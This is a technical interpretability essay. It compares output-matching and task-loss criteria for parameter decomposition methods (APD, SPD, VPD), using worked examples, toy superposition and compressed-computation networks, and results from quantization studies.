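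With three tokens, every possible prediction is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty in one token. Predictions that leave the loss at 0.511 lie on a line across the triangle, where the first token has probability 0.6. Predictions that don't raise the loss fill the smaller triangle between this line and the first token's corner, or 16% of the total area. Only predictions near the target model's point on the line pass output matching. The first ablation moves the prediction along the line, too far to pass output matching, and the second moves it off the line towards the first token's corner.

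The third row is the reverse case. A KL divergence of 0.0014 passes output matching at any ordinary tolerance, but the loss on this input rises from 6.91 to 9.21 because the ablation cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of ten. KL divergence weights this change by the probability the target model assigned to the token, which was only 0.001. If the target model had been evenly split between two tokens, a KL divergence of 0.0014 could have changed the loss by only about 0.05. Although equal outputs imply equal loss, nearly equal outputs do not guarantee nearly equal loss on one input, at least when the target model assigned the correct token a very low probability.

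How much this matters depends on whether the target model gave the rare token the right probability. If the token does follow one time in a thousand, the loss rises by 2.30 that one time and falls by 0.0009 each of the other 999 times, for an average rise of 0.0014, which equals the KL divergence. If the token actually follows one time in ten, the average rise is 0.23, more than 160 times the KL divergence.

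### When the averages agree

A model is Bayes-optimal if, for every input, its predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies of what comes next. (With squared error, the equivalent is to output the average correct answer for each input.) For such a model, $r=p$, and the second term averages to zero over the possible labels. The average rise in task loss then equals the KL divergence, so in aggregate the two criteria give the same verdict on any ablation.

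In the first ablation in the table, for example, if the three tokens follow with true frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss stays the same 60% of the time, rises by 1.10 nats 30% of the time and falls by 1.10 nats 10% of the time. On average it rises by 0.22 nats, which equals the KL divergence. If the second and third tokens are instead equally common, at 0.2 each, the average change is zero. If their true frequencies are 0.1 and 0.3, the ablated network has the right probabilities, and the loss falls by 0.22 nats on average. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the true frequencies.

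Since KL divergence cannot be negative, an ablation can lower the average loss only if the target model is not Bayes-optimal on that data. Removing parts of the modular-addition network lowers its loss, so the network must have been making avoidable errors.

Language models are not Bayes-optimal either, since larger ones predict the same text better. But the averages can agree under a weaker condition. The second term is a product of the target model's errors and the changes in its logits, so it averages to zero whenever the two are unrelated. For example, if the changes are random noise that averages to zero and doesn't depend on which token comes next, the expected rise in loss equals the expected KL divergence, however poor the target model's predictions are.

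Quantization, which stores a network's weights at lower precision, is a practical example of a change that resembles added noise. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) plots how quantization changes the log-probability of each token in a text, and the changes look like symmetric noise. The paper argues that any amount of such noise leaves perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) unchanged. This is slightly too strong, because the probabilities still have to sum to 1. With the prediction $(0.6,0.3,0.1)$, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each logit raises the expected loss by about 0.024 nats. But the loss on any particular token typically moves by 0.15 to 0.34 nats, so the paper is still right that, in practice, the average doesn't show most of the change.

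Their results on question answering show the same thing when task performance is measured by accuracy. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect. Removing layers, which is closer to ablation, had a similar effect. As they dropped more of the last layers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed little while the number of switched answers rose almost linearly.

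Such damage can turn about as many wrong answers correct as correct answers wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices, which is smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. In the largest Llama 2 model, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones, and a fair number of those incorrect answers became correct. On MMLU, KL divergence from the original model had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the number of changed answers.

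KL divergence is less informative about whether a change helps. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) finds that it consistently predicts how often a quantized model disagrees with the original, but predicts the direction of those disagreements only for some tasks and levels of quality. This is expected from the identity, since KL divergence alone does not determine the sign of the second term. These studies apply only partly to parameter decomposition, because quantization spreads small errors over all the weights, whereas ablating a component removes one particular computation. The effect of ablation on the logits is more likely to be systematic, and might well correlate with the target model's errors.

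Work on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a small number of active features, gives closer evidence that the two measures move together. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small to preserve the model's output, as measured by KL divergence. They measured how much the cross-entropy rose when the autoencoder's output replaced the original activations. For the same number of active features, the rise was less than 45% of that for autoencoders trained only to reconstruct activations. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) significantly improved cross-entropy with a short period of KL training at the end. So training for output matching also preserves much of task performance. None of the training objectives that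 Braun, Taylor and colleagues compared used labels, so their results don't show whether training on the task loss would preserve the output equally well.

For a parameter decomposition, one could measure the second term by subtracting the average KL divergence from the average rise in cross-entropy, provided both were measured with the same masks. Bushnaq and colleagues report both quantities for VPD, but with different masks, so subtracting one from the other is not valid. Cross-entropy rises by 0.13, from 2.71 to 2.84, under random masks that leave out the Delta-component. The average KL divergence is 0.24 when random subsets of the matrices are masked and the Delta-component is included. The difference of −0.11 is therefore not evidence that the ablations partly correct the target model's errors.

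### One label per input

Even for a Bayes-optimal model, average agreement between the two tests gives limited help to a method that decides which components matter for each input. Each position in a text has only one next token, and the loss on that token is a noisy estimate of the average loss over all the tokens that could have followed.

For a small change in the output of a Bayes-optimal model, the change in loss on a random label has a mean equal to the KL divergence and a variance of about twice the KL divergence. If the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, the standard deviation is about 0.14 nats, fourteen times the mean. It takes about 200 similar positions, or $2/\mathrm{KL}$ in general, for the average change in loss to be as large as its standard error. Comparing the full output distributions gives the KL divergence at a single position without label noise.

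A learned importance predictor could reduce this problem by averaging over many inputs during training. SPD's predictor gets only the subcomponent's inner activation, so if trained on the task loss, it would have to give the same importance to all inputs with the same inner activation, whatever their labels. For a well-calibrated target model, it might learn roughly the same importances as it would with output matching, but more slowly.

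VPD's predictor, however, reads the text in both directions, so it has information about the next token. If it were trained on the task loss, it could learn to set importances that suit the particular label, for example by dropping a subcomponent only when it supports a wrong token. The argument that output matching and task loss agree relies on averaging over labels, which assumes that the predictor cannot know them in advance, and this assumption fails for VPD.

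### Small changes to the weights

The identities hold for ablations of any size. For small ones, calculus shows which directions in weight space each criterion treats as flat. Suppose one moves the weights from $\theta^*$ to $\theta^*+\delta$. The KL divergence from the target model's output is zero at $\theta^*$ and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero on every input. Its leading term is quadratic:

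$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,\qquad F=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J .$$

The matrix $J$ holds the gradients of the logits with respect to the weights. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, a standard statistical measure of how strongly a distribution responds to changes in its parameters. *Bayesian inference under small sample size* (2020) derives the general result that the Fisher matrix is the curvature of the KL divergence at the true parameters.

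The task loss has two further terms:

$$\Delta L\approx g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(F+E)\,\delta,\qquad g=J^\top(p-r),\qquad E=\sum_k(p_k-r_k)\,\nabla^2z_k .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the task loss on this input, and $\nabla^2z_k$ is the curvature of the $k$-th logit as a function of the weights. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) writes the curvature of a classifier's loss as a sum of this kind, made up of the Gauss-Newton matrix and a remainder that depends on the network's errors. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) shows that the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher matrix for both squared error and cross-entropy. The task loss and the KL divergence therefore share the term with $F$. The terms with $g$ and $E$ both contain the error $p-r$, and together they approximate the second term in the identity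 when the change is small.

On a single input with a single label, $p-r$ is zero only if the target model is completely certain of the correct token. Otherwise $g$ is generally not zero, and the task loss has a nonzero slope at the weights being decomposed. The slope averaged over the training data is zero if training has reached a minimum of the loss, but in practice stopping early and penalising large weights both leave some slope. Even at an exact minimum, $E$ need not average to zero.

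The language model decomposed with VPD has about 28 million weights outside its embedding. It computes the logits for each next token from 768 numbers, using a matrix that the decomposition leaves unchanged. To first order, keeping every logit fixed for one prediction therefore imposes at most 768 linear conditions on $\delta$, while keeping the loss fixed imposes one. Almost all directions are flat for a single prediction under either test. For a thousand predictions, keeping the logits fixed could impose up to 768,000 conditions, keeping each prediction's loss fixed would impose at most 1,000, and keeping only the average loss fixed would impose one.

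As these counts suggest, the task loss always has more flat directions, but only to first order. If $F$ is zero along some direction, the logits don't change to first order (apart from a common shift, which doesn't affect the probabilities), so the slope of the task loss is also zero, but the remainder $E$ can still curve the loss there.

For example, a network with one weight $\theta$ might output $\theta^2$ when the correct answer is −1. The task loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, since a square can't be negative. Measured from that point, the squared change in output is $\theta^4$, while the task loss is $(\theta^2+1)^2=1+2\theta^2+\theta^4$. Moving the weight to 0.1 gives a squared output change of 0.0001 but raises the task loss by 0.0201, about 200 times as much, because only the loss has a second-order term. This is consistent with the rule that equal outputs imply equal loss, because the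 output does change, though very slowly near $\theta=0$.

A task-loss test can require either that the loss on an input not change or that it not rise. To first order, the first version accepts weight changes $\delta$ with $g\cdot\delta=0$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss, so it accepts $-\delta$ whenever it accepts $\delta$. The second version also accepts every $\delta$ with $g\cdot\delta<0$, about half of weight space, but rejects the opposite changes. The difference matters because an ablation moves the weights in only one direction, from the full component towards zero. If removing a component improves the prediction, the second version allows the removal and the first does not.

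For the average loss at a true local minimum, the two versions agree on small changes, since no small change can lower the loss. They can disagree on large changes, because removing a whole component may take the network well outside the region where the quadratic formula is accurate. For example, removing some parts of the modular-addition network improved its loss.

### What the behavioral loss fixes

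The behavioral loss from the 2024 paper on degeneracy, which averages the squared distance from the original network's outputs over a dataset, removes the terms with $g$ and $E$ by construction. Bushnaq and colleagues gave two reasons for using it. The first is that different functions can have equal training loss. The second is that they wanted to use the learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the region of low loss shrinks as the threshold is lowered and is well defined only at a local minimum. Researchers often want to interpret networks that have not reached a local minimum of the training loss. The behavioral loss is zero at the network's own weights and can't go lower, so every network is at a global minimum of its own behavioral loss, however badly it performs its task.

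Squared error isn't essential to this. They note that any measure would do if it is never negative and is zero only when the two networks agree on every input in the dataset. With squared error, the curvature at $\theta^*$ is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac1n\sum_x\sum_k\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial\theta_j},$$

which contains only gradients of the outputs and no labels. One can therefore trace flat directions to structure inside the network. For instance, if the activations entering a layer never vary along some direction on the dataset and have no constant part along it either, the weights that read from this direction can change freely without affecting any output.

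They also claim that the learning coefficient of the behavioral loss is always at least as high as that of the training loss, because zero behavioral loss is the stricter requirement. The one-weight network is a counterexample, with a learning coefficient of 1/4 for the behavioral loss and 1/2 for the training loss. Even if fewer weight settings preserve the outputs exactly than preserve the loss exactly, the behavioral loss can still grow more slowly near those settings.

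One proposal allows for noise by treating two networks as the same function if the behavioral loss between them is below some cutoff. How to choose the cutoff remains an open problem. One suggestion is to fit it to the question at hand, for example by using the variation between networks trained on the same task from different random starting points.

For squared error, such a cutoff also limits how much the task loss can change. If the average squared output change is $\epsilon$ and the target model's average task loss is $L^*$, the average task loss changes by at most $\epsilon+2\sqrt{\epsilon L^*}$. With $L^*=0.16$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit is 0.09, which equals the rise in the example where the output dropped from 1.6 to 1.5. A cutoff on the average KL divergence doesn't limit the change in task loss in this way, because the target model may give some rare tokens far too little probability.

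The behavioral loss in that paper covers a whole dataset, whereas APD looks for directions that are flat on only part of the data. As Braun and colleagues point out, nobody has to specify that part in advance. Output matching also works here without modification, because $\theta^*$ minimizes the distance from the target model's output on each input separately. At best, $\theta^*$ minimizes the task loss only on average.

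## What does each criterion let a decomposition drop, and what must it keep?

Take a network with two weights that outputs $f=x_1+0.2\,x_2$, where the inputs are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose a decomposition treats each weight as a component and deletes the second. The output moves by $0.2\,x_2$, so the average squared change in output is $0.2^2=0.04$. The effect on the task loss depends on what the network should have computed:

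| Correct answer | Loss with both weights | Loss without the second | Change in task loss | Squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| $x_1+0.1\,x_2$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 |
| $x_1+0.2\,x_2$ | 0 | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.04 |
| $x_1+0.4\,x_2$ | 0.04 | 0.16 | +0.12 | 0.04 |

If the correct answer is $x_1$, deleting the second weight reduces the error. If it is $x_1+0.1\,x_2$, the model overshoots with the weight by as much as it undershoots without it, so deleting the weight leaves the task loss unchanged. The two measures agree when the target model is perfect, as in the third row. In the last row, the weight is half as large as it should be, and deleting it raises the task loss by three times the output-matching error.

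More generally, if the weight is $w$ and its best value is $b$, deleting the weight changes the loss by $b^2-(b-w)^2=w(2b-w)$. The loss rises only if $w$ has the same sign as $b$ and is less than twice as large as $b$ in magnitude. The output error from deleting the weight is $w^2$ for any $b$.

The two criteria also differ on partial ablations. When the correct answer is $x_1+0.1\,x_2$, halving the second weight makes the network exactly right, so the loss falls from 0.01 to 0. Removing the rest of the weight brings the loss back to 0.01. Full deletion would therefore pass a task-loss test that allows no change, but half deletion would fail it. Both would pass a test that only rules out a rise in loss. The output error grows throughout, to 0.01 when the weight is halved and 0.04 when it is gone.

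### Errors, wrong answers and interference

Larger networks have mechanisms that correspond to the first row of the table. Suppose one component of a language model stores the false claim that the sky is green, and the training text mostly continues with "blue". Deleting the component lowers the loss, so a task-loss test that only forbids the loss from rising would count the component as inactive on the inputs where it acts. The stricter version of the test and output matching would both keep it.

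Both versions can miss a component that only moves probability between wrong answers, as in the earlier "sky" example. Whether they detect it depends on which word actually comes next.

When mechanisms share neurons or dimensions, each can leak a little into outputs that belong to others. This interference noise is a problem for output matching, which penalizes a decomposition for removing it. If the output would otherwise be correct, deleting a source of noise of size $n$ produces a squared output-matching error of $n^2$ but lowers the squared task loss by the same amount. If all 100 components of a network leak a little on every input, exact output matching requires keeping all 100, even if only one does anything useful.

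In the description-length accounting behind APD, describing one active rank-one component out of 100 takes about 17 bits if each attribution has 10 bits of precision. Describing all 100 takes at least 1,000 bits, even if one lists the attributions in a fixed order and omits the names. The extra 983 bits describe leakage. This is the best argument I know of for a task-loss test, which lets a decomposition leave out machinery that does no useful work.

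In the table, the same two weights get four different verdicts, though only the labels differ between the rows. Output matching requires a decomposition to reproduce the network's behavior, including its errors. Anyone who wants to know why a model makes a certain mistake needs the component that produces it, so a test that rewards deleting that component is unsuitable for that purpose.

In practice, every output-matching method tolerates some output error. Braun and colleagues expect this to be necessary in networks that compute in superposition. They write in a footnote that ablations in these networks should preserve the output only up to an error about the size of the noise already in it. But with a tolerance, whether a component can be dropped depends on the size of its effect on the output, not on its usefulness. With a tolerance of 0.05, output matching would delete the second weight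 in every row of the table, including the last, where the loss would quadruple.

### Recovering features from superposition

Toy networks with known mechanisms offer a way to check which of these problems arise in practice. The simplest is a toy model of superposition, which stores more features than it has dimensions:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

The network has to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. One version compresses 5 features into 2 dimensions, and another compresses 40 into 10. Each feature is zero 95% of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

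Each column of $W$ is the direction in the middle layer that represents one feature. The natural decomposition gives every column its own component, with zeros everywhere else. These components sum to $W$, and each has rank one. When only one feature is present, its column alone gives almost the same output as the whole matrix, because the bias and the ReLU remove the small overlaps with other features. Braun and colleagues therefore treat the columns as the mechanisms that a good method should find.

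The word "almost" matters because active features can produce output for an inactive one. In the small version, the five columns can form a regular pentagon. In an idealised case, each column has length 1 and the bias is −0.31. When only feature 1 is on, at full strength, each of its neighbours receives an overlap of 0.31, which the bias cancels. When features 1 and 3 are both on at full strength, feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each. Its output after the bias is therefore 0.31, although its input is 0.

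Reproducing that false output requires column 2, so exact output matching counts the component for feature 2 as used on an input that doesn't contain feature 2. Deleting the column lowers the squared error against the labels by about 0.1.

Both APD and SPD match the target model's outputs, so both face this problem. Braun and colleagues and Bushnaq and colleagues score their decompositions in the same way. For each column of $W$, they find the component whose matching column points most nearly in the same direction. They report the average cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, and the average ratio of their lengths:

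| Toy model | APD cosine | APD length ratio | SPD cosine | SPD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, extra identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, extra identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD recovered the directions to within about four or five degrees, so interference noise did not stop it from finding the mechanisms. But it was fragile in the smallest network, where Braun and colleagues had to compute attributions from the decomposed model instead of the target model. This change didn't help elsewhere, and they suspect it was needed because of the large amount of interference in two dimensions.

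The last two rows come from a harder test that Bushnaq and colleagues added. They inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, into the middle of the network. The network needs this matrix on almost every input, so the right answer is one subcomponent per feature plus one for each dimension of the middle layer. In the small network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents in each matrix and ended with five of non-negligible size in one matrix and two in the other. APD failed on this network.

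### Why did APD's components shrink?

APD's components are about 11% too short in the small network and 6% too short in the larger one. Since the components still sum to $W$, the missing length must be in other components.

Braun and colleagues conjecture that a forced trade-off between output matching and the Schatten norm penalty on the size of each active component causes the components to absorb small pieces of one another. They suspect that in this network the absorbed pieces reproduce interference noise in the target model's output.

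A penalty on size can shrink components even without noise. Suppose a component of length $s$ should have length 1, and training minimises $(1-s)^2+0.2\,s$. The minimum is at $s=0.9$. The missing 0.1 can move to other components, which are penalised for it only on the inputs where they are active. If the noise were instead the main cause, shrinkage would be a side effect of output matching itself, and a task-loss test might avoid it.

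SPD's results suggest that the penalty is the explanation. SPD compares outputs with those of the same target models, including their interference, yet its length ratios are within about 3% of 1. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to their penalty, which grows with a subcomponent's importance but not with the size of its weights. The importances can still shrink, but this does little harm because a subcomponent may always be left whole.

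So output matching alone does not make components shrink. This doesn't quite refute the conjecture, because SPD also differs from APD in other ways. SPD's subcomponents have rank one, and the columns of $W$ point in different directions, so a subcomponent that contains one column cannot also contain pieces of the others. An APD component can, so noise might still push APD's components to absorb one another.

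SPD also dropped the top-k rule, which may have been a third cause. In the larger, 40-feature network, an average input contains two features, but the listed settings let APD activate only one component per input on average. In the small network, the averages are 0.25 features and 0.211 components. For another toy model, Braun and colleagues found that APD is more likely to combine several functions in one component when too few components are active. The top-k rule can't fully explain the shrinkage either, because the larger network has the greater shortfall but shrank less. Running APD with rank-one components, then removing the size penalty and the top-k rule one at a time, would separate the causes.

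### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

Superposition concerns storage, but Braun and colleagues also wanted a network that carries out more computations than it has neurons, which they call compressed computation. They used the network described earlier, which should output $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for each of 100 inputs. Each input is zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1.

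The network first maps the 100 inputs to random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. One path carries them straight to the output and supplies $x$. The other goes through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ to 50 ReLU neurons and back through a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, and should supply the 100 values of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The trained network treats all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input affects several neurons, and each neuron contributes to the outputs for several inputs. The network's loss is lower than it would be under the obvious strategy of giving each neuron one function and ignoring the other 50 functions.

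APD started with 130 components, to allow for some dying during training, and found one for each of the 100 inputs. To check them, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly each neuron reads from an input by how strongly it writes to the corresponding output. Most components used the same neurons that the target model uses for the same input, but with smaller values.

Here they trace much of the shrinkage to the top-k rule. Inputs have one active feature on average, but APD activated an average of 1.28 components and used the extra ones to spread one function over several components. When they allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a noticeable share of the functions. Training with an average of one active component reduced this problem, but then more components served two functions. Their explanation does not involve interference noise.

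Braun and colleagues next used a half-ablation test to check whether the components for absent inputs are idle. They ran the network with a random half of its components deleted. In one version they always kept the components for the inputs that were present, and in the other they always deleted them. They then measured the squared error between each version's outputs and the target model's.

With one input set to 1, they repeated this 10,000 times. Deleting unrelated components changed the output only slightly, while deleting the relevant one ruined it. The pattern held on the training distribution, except that the errors fell into two clusters because some components also helped process a second input.

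This output-matching test gives good evidence that the components specialise, but it does not use the labels. If deleting unrelated components removed some leakage and brought the output closer to the labels, the change would count as damage.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on the same network and also found 100 subcomponents in $W_{\text{in}}$, one per input. These match the target model's neurons more closely than APD's components do. APD split $W_{\text{out}}$ into about 100 pieces, one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that are mostly active together. They interpret these 50 as a single block of rank 50. They had not known beforehand which result to expect, but they think SPD's is right and attribute APD's to a poor choice of $k$.

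APD and SPD both match the outputs of the same network, so output matching alone did not settle the structure of $W_{\text{out}}$. SPD's result also depends on its importance penalty, which sets how much output error the method allows. When it allows little error, $W_{\text{out}}$ is one block. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised the penalty too far, the output error rose and $W_{\text{out}}$ split into roughly one subcomponent per input, so that it looked like 100 separate mechanisms, much like APD's result.

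I suspect the explanation is leakage, the small unwanted values at the 99 outputs that should be zero. If a decomposition has to match those values too, it needs the whole matrix, which takes at least 50 rank-one pieces to write. It can use fewer pieces, one per active input, if small errors are acceptable.

### More layers, and a network built by hand

Spreading the 50 neurons over two layers made the task harder for APD. APD still found components that use neurons in both layers, but more of them served two inputs. Forcing the components to have rank one in each layer nearly removed the problem. SPD again found 100 groups of input subcomponents and one rank-50 output block, now spanning both layers. It also handled a three-layer network with 51 neurons and 102 inputs, although the results for these deeper networks varied with the random seed. In the two-layer case, the contributions were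 slightly too large, for reasons that Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on a network whose mechanisms they had set by hand. The network approximates four wavy functions, using ten neurons for each, and separate on-off inputs determine which functions are added together. The best APD run, which they describe as cherry-picked from many, reproduced the target's output almost perfectly. But some of its components had nonzero weights where the target's are zero, and some output weights ended up in the wrong component. A decomposition can therefore match the target's outputs closely and still have visible errors in its weights.

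The SPD results also call for caution because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the VPD paper, earlier applications of SPD measured the output error only under random ablations, not adversarially chosen ones. This matters less for the toy model of superposition than for most models, because we can compare its subcomponents directly with the columns of $W$.

### Does the network really compute 100 functions?

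The compressed-computation results depend on the assumption that the target model has 100 mechanisms to find. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*.

Their argument starts from the path that carries the inputs straight to the output. The 100 random directions are not exactly at right angles, so this path delivers each input together with a small leak into the other outputs. To get the total right, the neurons have to supply

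$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ cancels the leak. With 1,000 dimensions, the entries of $M$ off the diagonal are typically about 0.03 in size. Bhagat and colleagues describe $Mx$ as noise in the labels. It is an unusual sort of noise, since $M$ stays fixed throughout training and the neurons can learn it.

They then trained the neurons directly on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx$ and varied $M$. Ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 0.167, so computing 50 functions perfectly and ignoring the rest gives 0.083 per function when $M=0$. On sparse inputs, the network beat this figure only when $M$ was nonzero. The advantage grew with the size of $M$, up to entries of about 0.03. When they took a network trained with $M$ and continued training it on clean labels, its loss immediately returned to the baseline, which makes it unlikely that $M$ merely helps training find a clever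 solution.

The weights are consistent with this account, since the directions that the neurons read and write lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space that $M$ determines. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from $M$ alone, using a standard matrix factorisation. These weights beat the baseline too, but did not reach the trained network's loss. The mechanism remains only partly understood.

I think this does very little damage to the decomposition results for $W_{\text{in}}$, because the split they recover exists for any weights, whether or not the network computes in superposition. The 100 input directions are linearly independent, so one can always split $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 rank-one pieces that each respond to a single input (apart from a part of the matrix that no input reaches). When an input is zero, its piece contributes nothing. Finding the split shows that SPD and APD can solve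 a hard optimisation problem, but not that the network computes 100 separate functions.

### What would a task-loss test have recovered?

None of these studies decomposed the network with a task-loss test, so what follows is inference from their measurements.

The answer would probably be the same for $W_{\text{in}}$. The pieces for absent inputs contribute nothing, so both tests allow their removal. If one input is 1, deleting its piece lowers the corresponding output from about 1.6 to 1.0, so output matching requires the piece. Task loss requires it too, because the correct value is 2 and the squared error there rises from 0.16 to 1, far more than small gains at other outputs could offset.

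I expect the two criteria to differ on $W_{\text{out}}$, which can be split into 100 pieces that each write to a single output. Suppose input $i$ is 1 and all others are 0, and let $c$ be what the neurons add to some other output $k$ through its piece. To cancel the leak, they would have to add $M_{ki}$. This is the two-weight network again, with $w=c$ and $b=M_{ki}$, so deleting the piece changes the loss by $c\,(2M_{ki}-c)$.

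If $c=0.05$ and $M_{ki}=0.03$, the deletion raises the loss by 0.0005. If $M_{ki}=0.02$, it lowers the loss by 0.0005. The output error is 0.0025 in both cases. A task-loss test would keep some of these pieces and drop others because of small chance differences in the random directions.

It is hard to say which would be more common. Braun and colleagues found that the neurons cause most of the noise at outputs that should be quiet, which suggests that $c$ often overshoots and that a task-loss test would drop many pieces. The decomposition of $W_{\text{out}}$ might then look like APD's, with about one piece per active input. But Bhagat and colleagues found a strong correlation between $M$ and the product of the two weight matrices, so part of what looks like noise is a useful correction. A task-loss test would have to keep that part.

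The result of the task-loss test would also depend on how we state the task. If we score the whole network against $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the neurons lower the loss by cancelling the leak. If we score the neurons alone against $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, cancelling the leak doesn't lower the loss, and anything they contribute to a quiet output is an error that the test would delete. Output matching gives the same result under both descriptions.

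Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) provide a cleaner test case in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the direct path, which makes $M$ zero, and trained two kinds of network on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all of them about equally well.

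They also worked out most of how the second network does this. Each input switches on its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The output matrix approximately inverts the input matrix. When they moved one input's neuron values onto another input's set of neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. Given the sets, a description with three numbers reaches 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while computing only 50 functions gives about 28 times the trained network's loss.

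The two tests should disagree sharply on this network. An average input shares neurons with up to 54 of the other 99 inputs, so it can leak into about half of the outputs, where the correct value is zero. Under strict output matching, a decomposition would have to keep the pieces of the output matrix that produce this leakage, but dropping them would improve its task loss. The network also undershoots its active outputs, because shrinking them keeps the leakage small, and only output matching would require a decomposition to preserve this undershoot.

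The network trained with squared error is a useful control because any method that identifies 100 functions in it is wrong. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to try APD and SPD on the network that learned all 100, but their paper doesn't include those runs.

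## Does it matter whether outputs are compared by KL divergence or squared error?

Output matching needs a distance $D$ between two outputs, and APD and SPD leave the choice open. Braun and colleagues give squared error and KL divergence as examples, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest KL divergence for language models. The toy networks in both papers output plain numbers, not probabilities, so squared error is the natural choice for them. VPD uses KL divergence throughout. On a language model, the two measures can differ by orders of magnitude for the same ablation, mostly where the target model is confident.

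Squared error is proportional to KL divergence when every output is equally uncertain. If we treat each output of a toy network as the mean of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence between the target model's Gaussians and the ablated network's is $\lVert f'-f^*\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. The outputs of a language model, however, are very unequal, since a few tokens usually hold most of the probability.

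### What each measure counts as a change

Let $p$ be the target model's probabilities, $q$ the ablated network's, and $\Delta z_i$ the change in the logit of token $i$. Because a log-probability is a logit minus a normalising constant, the KL divergence is exactly

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\ln\Big(\sum_i p_i e^{\Delta z_i}\Big)-\sum_i p_i\,\Delta z_i .$$

For small changes, we can replace $e^{\Delta z}$ with $1+\Delta z+\tfrac12\Delta z^2$ and $\ln(1+u)$ with $u-\tfrac12u^2$. The first-order terms cancel and leave

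$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\Big[\sum_i p_i\,\Delta z_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_i\,\Delta z_i\Big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\Delta z^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)\Delta z .$$

The term in square brackets is the variance of the logit changes over tokens drawn from $p$. The matrix on the right is the one inside the Fisher matrix. Squared error on the logits is $\sum_i\Delta z_i^2$, which does not involve the probabilities.

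Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero. But with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, adding 0.1 to every logit gives a squared error of about 503, summed over the vocabulary. Subtracting each output's average logit from its logits before comparing the outputs avoids this.

That correction doesn't remove the other difference, which is that squared error gives every token the same weight. Suppose an ablation moves each of the 50,277 logits up or down by 0.01 at random. The squared error is about 5, but the KL divergence is at most about 0.00005 nats. Another ablation lowers a single logit by 1, for a token with probability 0.5. Its squared error is 1 and its KL divergence is 0.12 nats. The first ablation therefore has about five times the squared error of the second, but at most about 1/2,400 of its KL divergence.

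The choice of measure affects how far the toy results on interference noise carry over to language models. In the compressed-computation network, a leak of 0.05 has the same squared error at any of the 99 quiet outputs. Under KL divergence, a logit change of 0.05 adds about 0.0003 nats to the divergence for a token with probability 0.5, but only about a billionth of a nat for a token with probability one in a million. A decomposition trained with KL divergence can therefore leave out most of the leakage into unlikely tokens, unless the leakage affects so many of them that their combined probability is significant.

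### Confidence in a settled answer

Take a language model that is choosing between two tokens, and an ablation that lowers the first token's logit by 1:

| | First token at 0.5 | First token at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after ablation | 0.269 | 0.997 |
| Squared error on logits | 1 | 1 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.120 | 0.0007 |
| Squared error on probabilities | 0.107 | 0.000006 |

The ablation changes the logits by the same amount in both columns, but the KL divergence is about 170 times smaller in the right-hand column because one token is already nearly certain there. When a token is nearly certain, even a large change in its logit hardly changes its probability.

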